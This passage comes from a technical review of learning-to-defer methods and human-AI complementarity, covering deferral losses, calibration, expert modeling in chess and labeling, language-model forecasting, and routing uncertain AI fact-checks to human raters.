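Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, tested a trained deferral rule on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% of the time on the others. The rule's implied estimate of the expert's accuracy was above 100% on 39.4% of the test images. Even with these values capped at 100%, the estimates differed from the expert's actual accuracy by 7.58 percentage points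 on average.

Their repair replaces the single set of shares with K + 1 separate yes-or-no questions: whether the image shows a cat, a truck, and so on through the K possible answers, and whether the expert will be right. Each question gets a probability that is guaranteed to lie between 0 and 1. The new loss is also consistent. In their tests, the average calibration gap fell to 3.01 points, and accuracy was as good or better. But the probabilities of the K answers no longer add up to 1, so only the top answer's probability is usable.

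An inflated estimate may not change who answers, since "defer" might have had the largest share anyway, but it does harm when someone relies on the number. If the system reports near-certainty that a person will be right when that person is right 40% of the time, nobody will ask for the second opinion that the case needs.

### Underfitting when consultation has a cost

People's time is expensive, so a designer may want to add a fixed cost c for each deferral. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022), in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, found that this can damage the classifier. The cost adds a term to the surrogate loss that rewards the network for giving some probability to every answer, including the wrong ones. Machine learning researchers use a mild version of this, called label smoothing, to keep classifiers from becoming overconfident, but here the smoothing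 can be very strong.

Consider a case that the person always gets wrong and whose correct answer is certain. With K possible answers, the ideal share of the correct answer is

(1 + c) / (1 + Kc)

and each wrong answer gets c / (1 + Kc). Without a fixed cost, the shares are 100% and 0%. With c = 0.1 and ten possible answers, they are 55% and 5%. With a hundred possible answers, they are 10% and 0.9%. The correct answer still has the largest share, so the surrogate remains consistent. But the margin is now so small that a network trained on limited data can easily put a wrong answer first. In an experiment with 100 classes, the classifier's accuracy fell even on its own training images as the cost rose. The original loss of Mozannar and Sontag uses a slightly tighter formula, which avoids the problem on cases the expert gets right but not on those the expert gets wrong.

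Narasimhan and colleagues propose two repairs, both of which keep the cost out of the classifier's training. One trains the system as if consultation were free, estimates both parties' chances of error, and brings in the cost only when deciding. It defers if

machine's chance of error > person's chance of error + c

If the machine is 70% likely to be right and the person 80%, the rule defers when the cost of deferring, c, is 0.05, because the machine's error probability of 0.30 is greater than the person's 0.20 plus c, or 0.25. It doesn't defer when c is 0.15, because that sum rises to 0.35. Changing c requires no retraining. The other repair freezes the classifier and trains only the "defer" score, with the cost included.

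On three image datasets, with neural networks that specialized in some of the classes as the experts, both repairs did better than the joint losses at most rates of deferral. The gains were largest when few cases went to the expert. At those rates, the joint losses did worse than the machine would have done alone. Both repairs depend on the first stage of training, so a poor classifier or a poor estimate of the expert's errors leads to worse decisions about when to defer.

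### Models too simple to learn everything

The consistency guarantee applies to a search over all possible functions. Suppose instead that the classifier can only draw a straight line. Half the cases follow a complicated pattern that the person knows perfectly, and a straight line can separate the other half without error. The best classifier fits only the second half and leaves the first to the person, so the team makes no mistakes. A classifier that tries to fit every case may do badly on both halves.

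The surrogate of Mozannar and Sontag pushes the classifier to fit every case, because its first term penalizes a low share for the correct answer even when the system defers. To counter this, they added a weight, α, that reduces the penalty on cases the person gets right. In a simulation with linear models, setting α to 0 made the team 6.4 percentage points more accurate than a system whose classifier ignored the person. That advantage disappeared with α at 1, the only value for which the surrogate is consistent.

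Mozannar and colleagues designed a different loss for this problem:

−2 · log( p(y) + 1{m = y} · p(defer) )

The new loss adds the two shares before taking the logarithm, so when the person was right, it doesn't matter whether the system answers correctly or defers. For example, suppose the person was right and the system gives a share of 98% to "defer" and 1% to the correct answer. The older loss is about 4.6, almost all of it a penalty for the low share on an answer that the system didn't need. The new loss is about 0.02. If the available models include a pair that makes no errors, minimizing the new loss over those models finds such a pair. This guarantee applies only to the true minimum. Because the loss isn't convex, gradient descent could stop at a worse solution, although it didn't in the paper's simulations.

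A classifier that has learned to rely on a person may be very inaccurate on the cases it normally defers, so it can't simply take over when the person is away. Mozannar and colleagues offer a compromise that mixes in some of the ordinary classification loss but loses the guarantee.

### Two models and a comparison

A much simpler way to apply the optimal rule is to train two models separately. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, argued that effective automation depends on estimating both the algorithm's and the human's error on each case. Their method trains a classifier as if there were no person, and a second model to predict whether the person will be right. The system defers when the second model's estimate of the person's chance of being right is higher than the classifier's confidence. This method is also consistent. It keeps the classifier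 useful on every case, and when a new person takes over, only the second model needs to change.

Mozannar and Sontag criticized the method because the classifier can't adapt to the person and because training two networks takes more data. With 2,000 training images and a simulated expert who knew five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes perfectly, the comparison method reached 62.3% accuracy and their surrogate reached 70.1%.

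The later comparison by Mozannar and colleagues shows how much these differences depend on the expert. The table gives the human-AI team's accuracy, in percent, on some of their tasks. The last column is selective prediction, the modern form of the reject option.

| Task | Source of the expert's answers | 2023 loss | "Defer"-class loss | One-vs-all loss | Two-model comparison | Machine's confidence only |
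|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data that straight lines can solve | Simulated | 97.9 | 89.1 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 88.2 |
| CIFAR-10, expert perfect on five classes | Simulated | 79.5 | 78.5 | 78.6 | 62.1 | 74.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | People | 96.9 | 96.0 | 96.3 | 96.8 | 96.6 |
| Hate speech | People | 92.4 | 91.3 | 91.9 | 92.1 | 92.6 |
| Very noisy photographs | People | 75.5 | 70.7 | 73.2 | 74.3 | 75.6 |
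| Chest X-rays, airspace opacity | People | 91.3 | 90.8 | 90.6 | 90.5 | 89.9 |

The choice of method makes a large difference with simulated experts, but with answers from real people the methods are mostly within a point or two of each other. Mozannar and colleagues recommend trying the two-model comparison first and say that it outperforms selective prediction. In their own results, however, selective prediction scored higher on six of the nine tasks that used real human answers, which weakens the case for their recommendation. The margins were small, but those six tasks give little sign that modeling the person helped.

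One likely reason is that the simulated experts have clear-cut weaknesses, such as five classes on which they guess at random, while real people's weaknesses are rarely so distinct. In the hate speech and X-ray data, each answer also comes from a randomly chosen annotator, so a model can't learn any one person's habits. The case for modeling the person is therefore strongest when one known person has large, stable weaknesses, and few of these datasets test that.

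Better accuracy can also hide a worse distribution of errors. Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged tweets as hateful or offensive if they were in African-American English. The gap was 23 percentage points for the classifier alone, 3 for a simulated expert who was equally accurate on both groups of tweets, and 45 for the team that used the two-model comparison. Their own surrogate was not significantly better. Madras and colleagues had proposed learning to defer partly to make decisions fairer, and they added a penalty for unequal error rates to the loss. Mozannar and Sontag's result suggests that such a penalty is necessary, since pairing a classifier with a fair person doesn't make the team fair.

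Recent work has tended to keep the classifier fixed, which is attractive when it is a large model that would be expensive to retrain. *Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts* (2025) shows how simple training the rejector can then be. With one expert and all errors equally bad, the rejector needs to learn only from cases that exactly one party gets right, because the outcome of the others is the same whoever answers. In the thousand cases of section 1, that leaves 270 training examples, 160 labeled "machine" and 110 labeled "person", and any standard yes-or-no classifier can learn from them. This shortcut has two drawbacks. Useful examples become rarer as both parties improve, and the rejector learns only which party is more likely to be right when exactly one of them is, so it can't warn that both are likely to be wrong.

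*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) also adds deferral to a classifier that is already trained. The method reweights the data twice, once toward cases the machine handles well and once toward cases the expert handles well. The ratio of the two weights for a given case is its deferral score. One version reproduces Chow's reject option, and another accounts for the expert's performance.

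### Several experts

With several experts, the optimal rule hardly changes. The system finds the expert most likely to be right on this case and defers to that expert if they are more likely to be right than the machine. Training is harder because the natural extension of the "defer"-class surrogate adds a term for every expert who was right.

*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) works out the effect of this. The shares now have to cover the K answers and all the experts. With the machine at 70% on a yes-or-no question and one expert at 80%, the machine's best answer had a share of 39%. With three identical experts at 80%, the weights add up to 1 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.4, and that share falls to 21%, although the two extra experts add no new ability. Cases that many experts get right, which tend to be the easy ones, also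 influence training more, in proportion to one plus the number of correct experts. *When More Experts Hurt* (2026) reports that the classifier underfits as a result. With a single expert, underfitting required a further condition, such as a fixed cost, but with several it follows from adding up the expert terms.

A method called PiCCE gives credit to only one correct expert per case, the one the system already scores highest. Montreuil and colleagues point out that training then pushes down the scores of the other correct experts. An expert with a small early lead can keep it indefinitely, and a specialist in a rare condition may never receive the cases only they could solve. Their fix divides probability among the classifier's possible answers and separately estimates whether each expert is right, so no expert's score affects another's. In tests on clothing images, it did better than the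 summed loss in all 36 matched comparisons.

According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), several early multi-expert losses have the same weakness with simple models as the single-expert losses they extend. Both can miss an error-free solution even when the available models include one.

All these methods assume that each expert has a fixed chance of being right on a given kind of case. They also need a record of which experts answered each training case correctly. This record is easy to get when the experts are software, but a hospital would have to ask every radiologist to read the same several thousand images.

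### Unfamiliar experts and few human answers

A system trained on one radiologist's answers may have to work with another. Madras and colleagues suggested training on answers pooled from many people, arguing that people's decisions show common trends. This assumes that a new person makes roughly the same errors as the average person. If two doctors have opposite weaknesses, a model of their average won't describe either doctor accurately.

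*Learning to Defer to a Population* (2024) assumes less, because it uses meta-learning to adapt to experts who were absent from training, as Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) explain in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*. In meta-learning, the system trains on many people so that it can adjust quickly to a new one. People may differ from one another, but a new person has to resemble someone the system has trained on, or at least differ from them in familiar ways.

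Human answers are scarce, even for a single person. Mozannar and Sontag tested a way to train with few of them, using 50,000 images with correct labels but no human answers, and 5,000 with both. They simulated an average annotator by sampling from real people's answers, and this annotator was right 95.2% of the time. A small model learned from the 5,000 images to predict where the annotator would err, and its predictions filled in for the missing answers on the other 50,000. The system then trained on both sets.

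With the surrogate, the team reached 96.3% accuracy. The two-model comparison, trained on the same data, reached 95.1%, no better than the annotator alone. It did give the annotator much less work, since the machine answered 79% of the images, compared with 52% under the surrogate. The surrogate method assumes that the 5,000 images show the person's typical pattern of errors. If a rare blind spot doesn't show up in those images, it will also be missing from the 50,000 guesses, and the system will keep confidently deferring such cases to the person.

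### Advice that travels with the case

A person who receives a case may do better with more information, such as an extra test result or a relevant document. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* describes a system that chooses both the expert and the information to send. It has to choose before seeing the information, so it compares average results. Suppose one doctor is wrong on 20% of cases of a certain type and a colleague on 25%. A laboratory test, whose price counts as 2 percentage points of error, would lower the colleague's error rate to 10% but wouldn't help the first doctor. The best choice is the colleague with the test, for a total of 12%.

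The paper proves that an obvious way to train such a system, multiplying a loss for choosing the expert by a loss for choosing the advice, can fail even with perfect data. In its example, the first expert has a penalty of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, and the second has a penalty of 0.20 either way, so the right choice is the first expert without advice. With one common form of the loss, the system scores each expert by twice the square root of the product of its two penalties and picks the expert with the lower score. The first expert scores 0.60 and the second scores 0.40, so the system picks the second, because the first expert's score includes the high penalty for advice that nobody would use.

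The proposed alternative uses one expert's unaided answer as a reference, because that answer is available for every training case. It estimates how often each other option fails when the reference is right and when it is wrong. If an option fails 10% of the time when the reference is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong, and the reference is wrong 20% of the time, the option's overall error rate is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 20%. The method makes better use of training cases that lack some of the advice.

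The assumptions suit software better than people. They are that the experts are fixed, that their unaided answers are known for every training case, and that the trainer can show each expert any available advice and record what changes. A person who has already answered a case can't consider it afresh with the advice, so a study with people would have to spread the combinations across many participants.

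### Limited time and queues

The optimal rule takes no account of how many cases the person already has. The simplest correction is a cap on the share of cases that the system may defer. Mozannar and colleagues write it as

P(r(x) = 1) ≤ β

where β is the largest share that the person has time for. With reliable estimates, the best way to respect the cap is to rank the cases by how much likelier the person is than the machine to be right and to defer from the top of the list. At a β of 10%, a case where the person leads by 40 points will go to the person, but one where the lead is 10 points may not.

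A cap on the average doesn't prevent queues. A radiologist who can read ten images an hour can keep up with an average of eight deferrals an hour, but if twenty arrive in one hour, ten will wait. A system could count the wait as part of the fixed cost c and raise c as the queue grows. The decision rule of Narasimhan and colleagues allows this without retraining. If the machine has a 70% chance of being right and the person has an 80% chance, the rule would defer when the queue is short and the cost is 0.05, and let the machine answer when the queue is long and the cost has reached 0.15. This depends on calibrated probabilities, because the decision now depends on the size of the person's advantage and not only on whether there is one.

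Both the cap and the rising cost assume that the person is as accurate at the end of a long queue as at the start. Mou and colleagues describe work by Zhang and colleagues (2026) that instead models the expert's accuracy as a function of accumulated workload and learns a deferral policy under a limit on the share of cases deferred. Other recent work allows the available experts and their reliability to change between rounds. Most learning-to-defer methods still treat the expert as fixed, and Mou and colleagues remark that such methods would apply equally well to software.

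## AI systems that predict a person's errors and their own

Learning to defer uses an estimate of who will fail only to choose who answers. An AI system that had this estimate itself could also concentrate on learning the cases that people find hard, correct a person's answer, or warn that its own answer is doubtful. It would need a model of both the person's errors and its own. Predicting people has worked best where there are many recorded human answers to learn from. How well the system can predict its own errors depends on whether it is less confident when it is wrong, which many tests of confidence don't measure.

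### Training a model to be strong where people are weak

Engineers usually train a model to be as accurate as possible on its own and only then decide when it should consult a person. In *Learning to Complement Humans*, Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020) argue that a model that can't get everything right should focus on the cases people get wrong and rely on people for the rest.

One version of their system makes three estimates: how likely each answer is, what the person would probably say, and how likely each answer would be once the person had said it. Together these give the value of asking. Suppose the machine puts the probability of cancer on a slide at 70%. If it answers alone, it says "cancer" and has a 70% chance of being right. Suppose also that there is a 60% chance that the pathologist would say "cancer", which would raise the probability to 95%, and a 40% chance that the pathologist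 would say "no cancer", which would lower it to 32.5%. In the second case the machine would switch to "no cancer" and be right 67.5% of the time. The chance of a correct answer after asking is therefore

0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.675 = 0.84

Asking the pathologist adds 14 percentage points, so the system does it when a consultation costs less than that gain is worth. If the probability of cancer would stay above 50% whatever the pathologist said, asking would be worth nothing, because the system's answer would not change.

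The usual approach trains the three estimates separately. Wilder and colleagues trained them together to minimize the team's loss, which is the sum of penalties for errors and for consultations. During training, the system blends the person's answer with the machine's, giving the person's answer more weight in cases where the system is more likely to consult them. As with some of the surrogate losses in section 3, the machine therefore learns mainly from the cases it will answer without consulting the person.

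The group tested this on two tasks. The first was Galaxy Zoo, in which volunteers sort images of galaxies into five classes. One volunteer's label served as the human answer, and the consensus of more than 30 volunteers served as the correct one. The second task was to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, using 127 slides. A panel of pathologists judged the slides under realistic time pressure, and an expert with unlimited time provided the correct answers. On both tasks, the teams did better than the machine or the people alone. The table shows the average reduction in the team's loss from training the three estimates together instead of separately.

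| Task | One-layer network | Two-layer network with 50 hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| Galaxies | 38.9% | 9.0% |
| Cancer, all errors equally bad | 4.5% | 0.03% |
| Cancer, missed cancers twice as bad | 5.1% | 1.7% |

The benefit was much smaller for the larger network, which has less need to specialize. Joint training probably helps today's large models less, except on tasks that are still hard for them.

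On the cancer slides, the jointly trained model learned to avoid errors where the pathologists made most of theirs. More than 68% of the pathologists' errors fell in a group containing just 10% of the slides, and two image features were enough to identify that group. The separately trained model erred on 29% of the group, while the jointly trained model made no errors on it. However, the jointly trained model made more errors on slides where the pathologists were almost perfect. Wilder and colleagues wanted this division of labor, but the group contained only about 13 of the 127 slides, and joint training reduced overall loss by only 2%.

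### Human errors in chess

Chess offers far more data, with hundreds of millions of games recorded online, and computers can check the moves. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) uses positions with at most six pieces, for which computers have worked out every result under perfect play. A blunder can therefore be defined exactly as a move that turns a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. The data included 24.6 million decisions by amateurs and 880,000 by top tournament players.

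The best single predictor was the share of legal moves that are blunders, which they call the blunder potential, β. A simple model describes its effect well. If players are c times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder, their blunder rate is

β / (c − (c − 1)β)

The formula fit best with c at about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the top players. When half the legal moves are blunders, it gives a blunder rate of about 6% for amateurs and 1% for top players. When nine in ten are blunders, the rates are 38% and 8%. Top players in very dangerous positions therefore blunder more often than amateurs in moderately dangerous ones.

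Anderson and colleagues trained a model to predict whether an amateur would blunder, using a dataset in which half the moves were blunders, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. Blunder potential alone gave 73% accuracy, and adding information about the opponent's possible replies raised this to 75%. The players' ratings alone gave 55% and the time left on the clock 53%, and adding them to the model did not raise its accuracy above 75%. Ratings were more useful for comparing different people in the same position, where they predicted blunders with 62% accuracy. In a few common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones.

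People were worse than the model at this task. In an online quiz, 720 chess players saw pairs of positions and had to pick the one where a player had blundered. They were right 69% of the time, while the model scored 79% on the same kind of question.

These results are good, but calculating the blunder potential requires knowing which moves are mistakes, which would rarely be possible in other fields. A system that can identify the mistakes also has no reason to hand the move to a person. The prediction could still help a teacher choose exercises or warn a player to slow down. In medicine, where the right answer isn't known in advance, a system would have to estimate a case's difficulty in some other way.

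McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, removed the restriction to solved positions. They trained nine neural networks, called Maia, to predict the move a person would make instead of the best one. Each network was trained on 12 million games by players at a different skill level. At their best, the networks matched 51% to 53% of players' moves. Leela, a strong chess engine that learned by playing itself, matched at most 46%, and Stockfish, a more traditional engine, at most 41%.

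Weakened versions of the chess engine Stockfish, which looked only a few moves ahead, still predicted strong players' moves better than weak players' moves. An AI system with the same overall accuracy as a person may therefore fail on quite different cases, so developers can't model human error just by making a good system worse.

A separate network did better than simpler methods at predicting whether a player's next move would be a blunder, defined in this study as a move that lowered the chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. Predicting which bad move a player will choose is harder. Maia became less accurate as the quality of the move fell, but it still predicted large mistakes better than Leela did.

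Later versions have improved on this. *Maia-2* (2024) replaces the nine networks with one that takes the players' ratings into account, and it improved on the original most clearly for errors and blunders. *Chessformer* (2026) introduced Maia-3, trained on fast online games from 2023 to 2025. According to *Amadeus* (2026), Maia-3 matches 57.1% of moves. That is only a few points higher than the 2020 result, which was measured on different positions, but no model could match every move because many positions have several reasonable ones.

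In the newer models, the player's skill also matters more than it seemed to in 2016. *Playing Dumb* (2026) collects more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder for weak players and the best move for strong ones. Although these are predictions rather than records of actual play, they show that the model has learned more than which positions are dangerous for everyone.

### Adapting to a new person

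A hand-off usually involves one person, not the whole group of players that a rating describes. Modeling an individual used to require a lot of data. *Matilda* (2026) describes earlier work in which further training on one player's games raised Maia's accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points, but only with at least 5,000 games. With about 1,000, the general model was often better. Maia4All, introduced in *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025), can work with about 20 games because it starts from the profiles of players it has already modeled.

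*L2CU* (Pitawela, Carneiro and Chen, 2026) uses a similar shortcut to help people label images and text. It groups the people in the training data by the mistakes they tend to make. One group might often label horses as deer and birds as planes. The system then trains a separate model for each group. A new user labels a small set of examples with known answers, and the system assigns the user to the group with the most similar mistakes.

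Suppose people in one group label 30% of horses and 95% of deer as "deer", never use that label for anything else, and see as many horses as deer. When one of them says "deer", the probability that the animal is a horse is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.95), or 24%. The model combines this information with the image and may change the label. Pitawela and colleagues report that on five datasets the corrected labels were consistently more accurate than the individual users' labels and those from leading alternative methods.

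The approach improves accuracy but doesn't save the person any time, because they still have to label every case. The profiles record only which classes a person confuses, so they can't represent someone who recognizes horses well except in fog.

Corrections also do harm when they change a right answer to a wrong one, so a model that improves one person's accuracy can lower the accuracy of someone who makes fewer errors. Suppose the model fixes 60% of a person's errors and spoils 5% of their correct answers. Someone who gets 800 of 1,000 cases right gains 120 correct answers and loses 40, which raises their accuracy from 80% to 88%. Someone who gets 950 right gains 30 and loses about 48, which lowers their accuracy from 95% to about 93%.

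Pitawela and colleagues exclude users who do better than the model's classifier on the small test set. This is a sensible precaution, but it means that their results come from people who were less accurate than the machine to begin with. The results don't show that the method can help a person who is more accurate than the machine overall but has a few blind spots.

### Asking a language model to correct people's forecasts

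Language models are trained on a lot of text about how people make mistakes, so they might predict human errors without a record of each person's answers. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) tested this with GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. The data were 7,383 human forecasts from ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events, and forecasts of the results of 43 social science experiments.

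They were interested in a person who doesn't know how good the AI's forecasts are. Someone who knew exactly how those forecasts related to the truth could benefit from any new information in them. Without that knowledge, the person needs a way of using the forecasts that helps under every plausible assumption about their quality. In the simplest version of their model, such a way exists only if

γ < δ × N

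Here γ and δ are worst-case values: γ measures how strongly the AI's errors might move together with the person's, and δ measures how closely the AI's forecasts follow the truth. N is the share of the variation in the person's forecasts that is noise. If δ is 0.4 and a quarter of the variation is noise, γ must be below 0.1. The condition always holds if the two parties' errors are unrelated or go in opposite directions, as long as the AI's forecasts contain some information. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, the AI has to be more accurate, or the person less accurate, for the condition to hold.

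The researchers tried several prompts to make the model's errors less like people's. In one, they asked it to predict the human errors and correct them, and in another, they asked it to reason as a contrarian. The table gives the correlation between the human and AI errors (1 when they always move together, 0 when they are unrelated) and the average squared error of a cautious combination of the two forecasts.

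| Forecasts used | Correlation, events | Combined error, events | Correlation, experiments | Combined error, experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone, after statistical adjustment | – | 0.154 | – | 0.00524 |
| With ordinary AI forecasts | 0.963 | 0.154 | 0.216 | 0.00510 |
| With AI asked to correct human errors | 0.995 | 0.154 | 0.175 | 0.00520 |
| With contrarian AI | 0.498 | 0.153 | −0.338 | 0.00490 |

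Asking the language model to correct people's errors about future events made its own errors more like theirs. Yet people's errors were highly predictable. The best statistical adjustment based on their forecasts alone reduced the average squared error from 0.514 to 0.154. An ordinary statistical method with access to the outcomes could therefore find a pattern that the model, working from a prompt, did not.

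The contrarian prompt did better. For the experiments, it reversed the direction of the correlation, which happened in only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and task. Combining these forecasts with people's gave an error about 6% lower than for people alone. The contrarian forecasts were less accurate than the ordinary ones, so a model can become more useful to a person while getting worse at the task.

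Byun and Wilder conclude that developers may need to train models to complement people, because prompting them to do so is unreliable. That agrees with the 2020 results, in which training changed where the machine erred. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, and newer ones may respond better to such prompts.

### Calibration and the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones

An AI system can be well calibrated and still be unable to predict which of its answers will be wrong. A system that is right on 66% of cases and reports 66% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. If another system reports 99% confidence for all its correct answers and 98% for all its wrong ones, it is badly calibrated, but anyone who knew the pattern could find every error.

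In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) call a system's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones metacognitive sensitivity. They measure it by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the system was more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means the system was more confident in every correct answer than in any wrong one. Developers can often fix poor calibration afterwards by adjusting the confidence scale, but this doesn't change the order of the answers, so the AUC stays the same. Improving the AUC usually requires changing the system or how it learns.

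Li and Steyvers tested how much this ability matters to a team. They showed 110 people short animations of colored dots and asked which color was the most common. Each participant worked with one of five AI assistants, whose accuracy and confidence the researchers controlled. In each of 100 trials, participants answered, saw the AI's answer and confidence, had a chance to change their own answer, and then learned the correct one.

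| AI's accuracy | AI's AUC | People's accuracy before advice | People's accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

With the AI's accuracy fixed at 66%, people's final accuracy was 11 percentage points higher with the best confidence signal than with the worst. The assistant with 55% accuracy and an AUC of 0.99 brought people to 78%, so it helped them more than much more accurate assistants with less informative confidence. A less accurate assistant can't help more if the person is only guessing, because the person should then accept every answer and only the AI's accuracy matters.

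Participants did not make full use of the confidence signal. Someone who followed the assistant on the 66% of cases it got right, and was right on 53% of the rest, would score 66 + 0.53 × 34, or 84%. Participants scored 78%. That is still a strong result for a simple aid, but the experimenters had designed the confidence signal to be informative.

### How well real systems detect their own errors

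Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI system must pick it from 24 candidates. Only the person can see the target pattern, and only the AI can see the pieces. An instruction such as "the pink piece" may fit several pieces.

GPT-4.1 placed the right piece 53% of the time, but the probabilities it assigned to its choices averaged 97%. Rescaling lowered the average to 53%, which removed the overconfidence but did not help separate right placements from wrong ones. The AUROC (the same measure as Li and Steyvers's AUC) was 0.64 before rescaling and 0.62 after. Asking the model separately how likely each piece was to be the intended one gave similar results, with an average confidence of 55% and an AUROC of 0.65.

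The researchers then tested how well the entropy of these stated beliefs, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over the pieces, separated wrong placements from right ones for GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.66, meaning that the model was more uncertain about a randomly chosen wrong placement than a randomly chosen right one 55% to 66% of the time. A rule that flagged the more uncertain half of the placements would catch 57% to 68% of the errors, but it would also flag 41% to 48% of the correct placements. Every AUROC was below the 0.76 that gave people only a small benefit in the dots experiment, though the tasks are too different for an exact comparison.

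The models detected some causes of error better than others. Their uncertainty rose when the instructions were vague. When the researchers added pieces that resembled the target, errors rose sharply but uncertainty hardly changed, so it was a poor guide to these errors. The model often moved its belief from the right piece to a wrong one, rather than dividing it among the similar pieces, and remained almost as confident.

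Poorly aimed warnings can make people's decisions worse. Poelitz and colleagues asked 210 people to judge recorded placements by GPT-4.1. When the AI described the piece it had chosen but gave no warning, people accepted 57% of the wrong placements and 79% of the right ones. Adding warnings only to placements the researchers knew were wrong lowered these figures to 36% and 74%. When the model's own uncertainty triggered the warnings, people accepted 50% of the wrong placements and only 60% of the right ones. The test was hard for the model, because its stated beliefs had an AUROC of 0.50, which is chance level, on the placements chosen for this study.

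The models rarely asked for clarification themselves. When they saw the pieces as images, GPT-4.1 asked on 3.5% of instructions, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%. GPT-5's questions were fairly well targeted. It asked on 22% of the instructions that had led to a wrong placement in the recorded sessions, and on 11% of those that had led to a correct placement. When it was given written descriptions of the pieces instead of images, it asked more often, but at about the same rate for both groups of instructions.

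Models may already contain some of the information needed to predict their own errors better. In *Stop Before You Fail*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave mathematics competition questions to four models that reason at length before answering. They recorded each model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally, after it read a question but before it began to reason. A simple classifier trained on these numbers predicted with 97% to 99% accuracy whether the model would solve the question.

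That is much better than the puzzle results, but the questions came from several competitions of different difficulty, and Zhang and colleagues caution that the classifier may partly be detecting how hard a question is. A difficult competition problem probably looks difficult from the start, but a model has no such sign when it confuses two similar puzzle pieces. The result also differs from Danesh and colleagues' finding in section 2 that an agent's internal representations were usually less informative than the raw situation.

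The models didn't make good use of this information. On questions they couldn't solve, they often reasoned at length without making progress. Zhang and colleagues used the hidden states, or the balance of confident and uncertain phrases in the reasoning, to stop such attempts early. This reduced the text the models generated by 63% to 94% while largely preserving accuracy. A separate classifier made the prediction from the hidden states, so this arrangement lies somewhere between an AI system that predicts its own failures and an outside failure predictor.

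### Sending low-confidence cases to human raters

Even an imperfect confidence signal can be useful for routing. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity* on a task that matters for overseeing AI, checking whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. Their AI rater searched the web for evidence and judged each of 1,918 sentences 50 times. They took its most common verdict as its answer and the share of valid attempts that agreed with that verdict as its confidence.

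The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and the majority verdict of several online raters was right on 80.6%. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when the researchers used the raters' verdict wherever the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. On those 280 sentences, the raters were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Both were less accurate on these sentences than overall, but the raters' accuracy fell less.

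The gain was real but small. The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain would probably be slightly smaller on new ones, though a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone. The larger limitation is that the AI made many of its errors confidently. Based on the reported accuracies, it made about 236 errors, of which about 111 were among the 280 low-confidence sentences. The other 125, more than half, were never sent to a person.

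Jain and colleagues also gave the raters help from the AI on its low-confidence cases. Search results and quotations from web pages raised individual raters' accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%, even though the AI was less accurate than the raters on these sentences. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts, this helped them if the AI was right but misled them if it was wrong, so there was no clear overall gain. Combining routing with the search results and quotations brought accuracy to 91.3%.

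This advantage had disappeared by a later round. The raters had had more practice, and their individual unassisted accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Routing to unassisted raters still worked, reaching 90.3%, but the evidence no longer improved their answers, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made their answers worse. The routing rule couldn't respond to this change because it used only the AI's confidence. It would send the same 280 sentences to a novice and to an experienced rater, even if the experienced rater had become better than the AI on many of the others.

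## People who learn where an AI system fails

The person can also learn where an AI system goes wrong and decide in each case whether to rely on it. This requires no record of the person's past answers, and it lets them use information the system lacks. For example, a doctor may know that a patient rarely takes prescribed medicine, even if the health record doesn't mention it. But the doctor has to learn from a limited number of cases where the system fails, remember it, and notice when it changes.

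### What makes an error boundary learnable

*Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) uses "mental model" to mean a person's guess at the system's error boundary. When the guess is wrong, the person accepts a bad answer or overrides a good one.

The boundary between an AI's successes and failures is easier to learn if it has a short description. A classifier that errs only for young patients with low blood pressure has a simpler boundary than one that also errs for old patients with high blood pressure. The boundary is also easier to learn if the errors are consistent. If the classifier gets 10% of the young patients with low blood pressure right, overriding it for that group is still a good rule, but experience will sometimes contradict the rule. Errors can be inconsistent because the AI has learned a simple rule that ignores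 exceptions, because the person can't see the features that separate its successes from its failures, or because the outcome itself is partly random.

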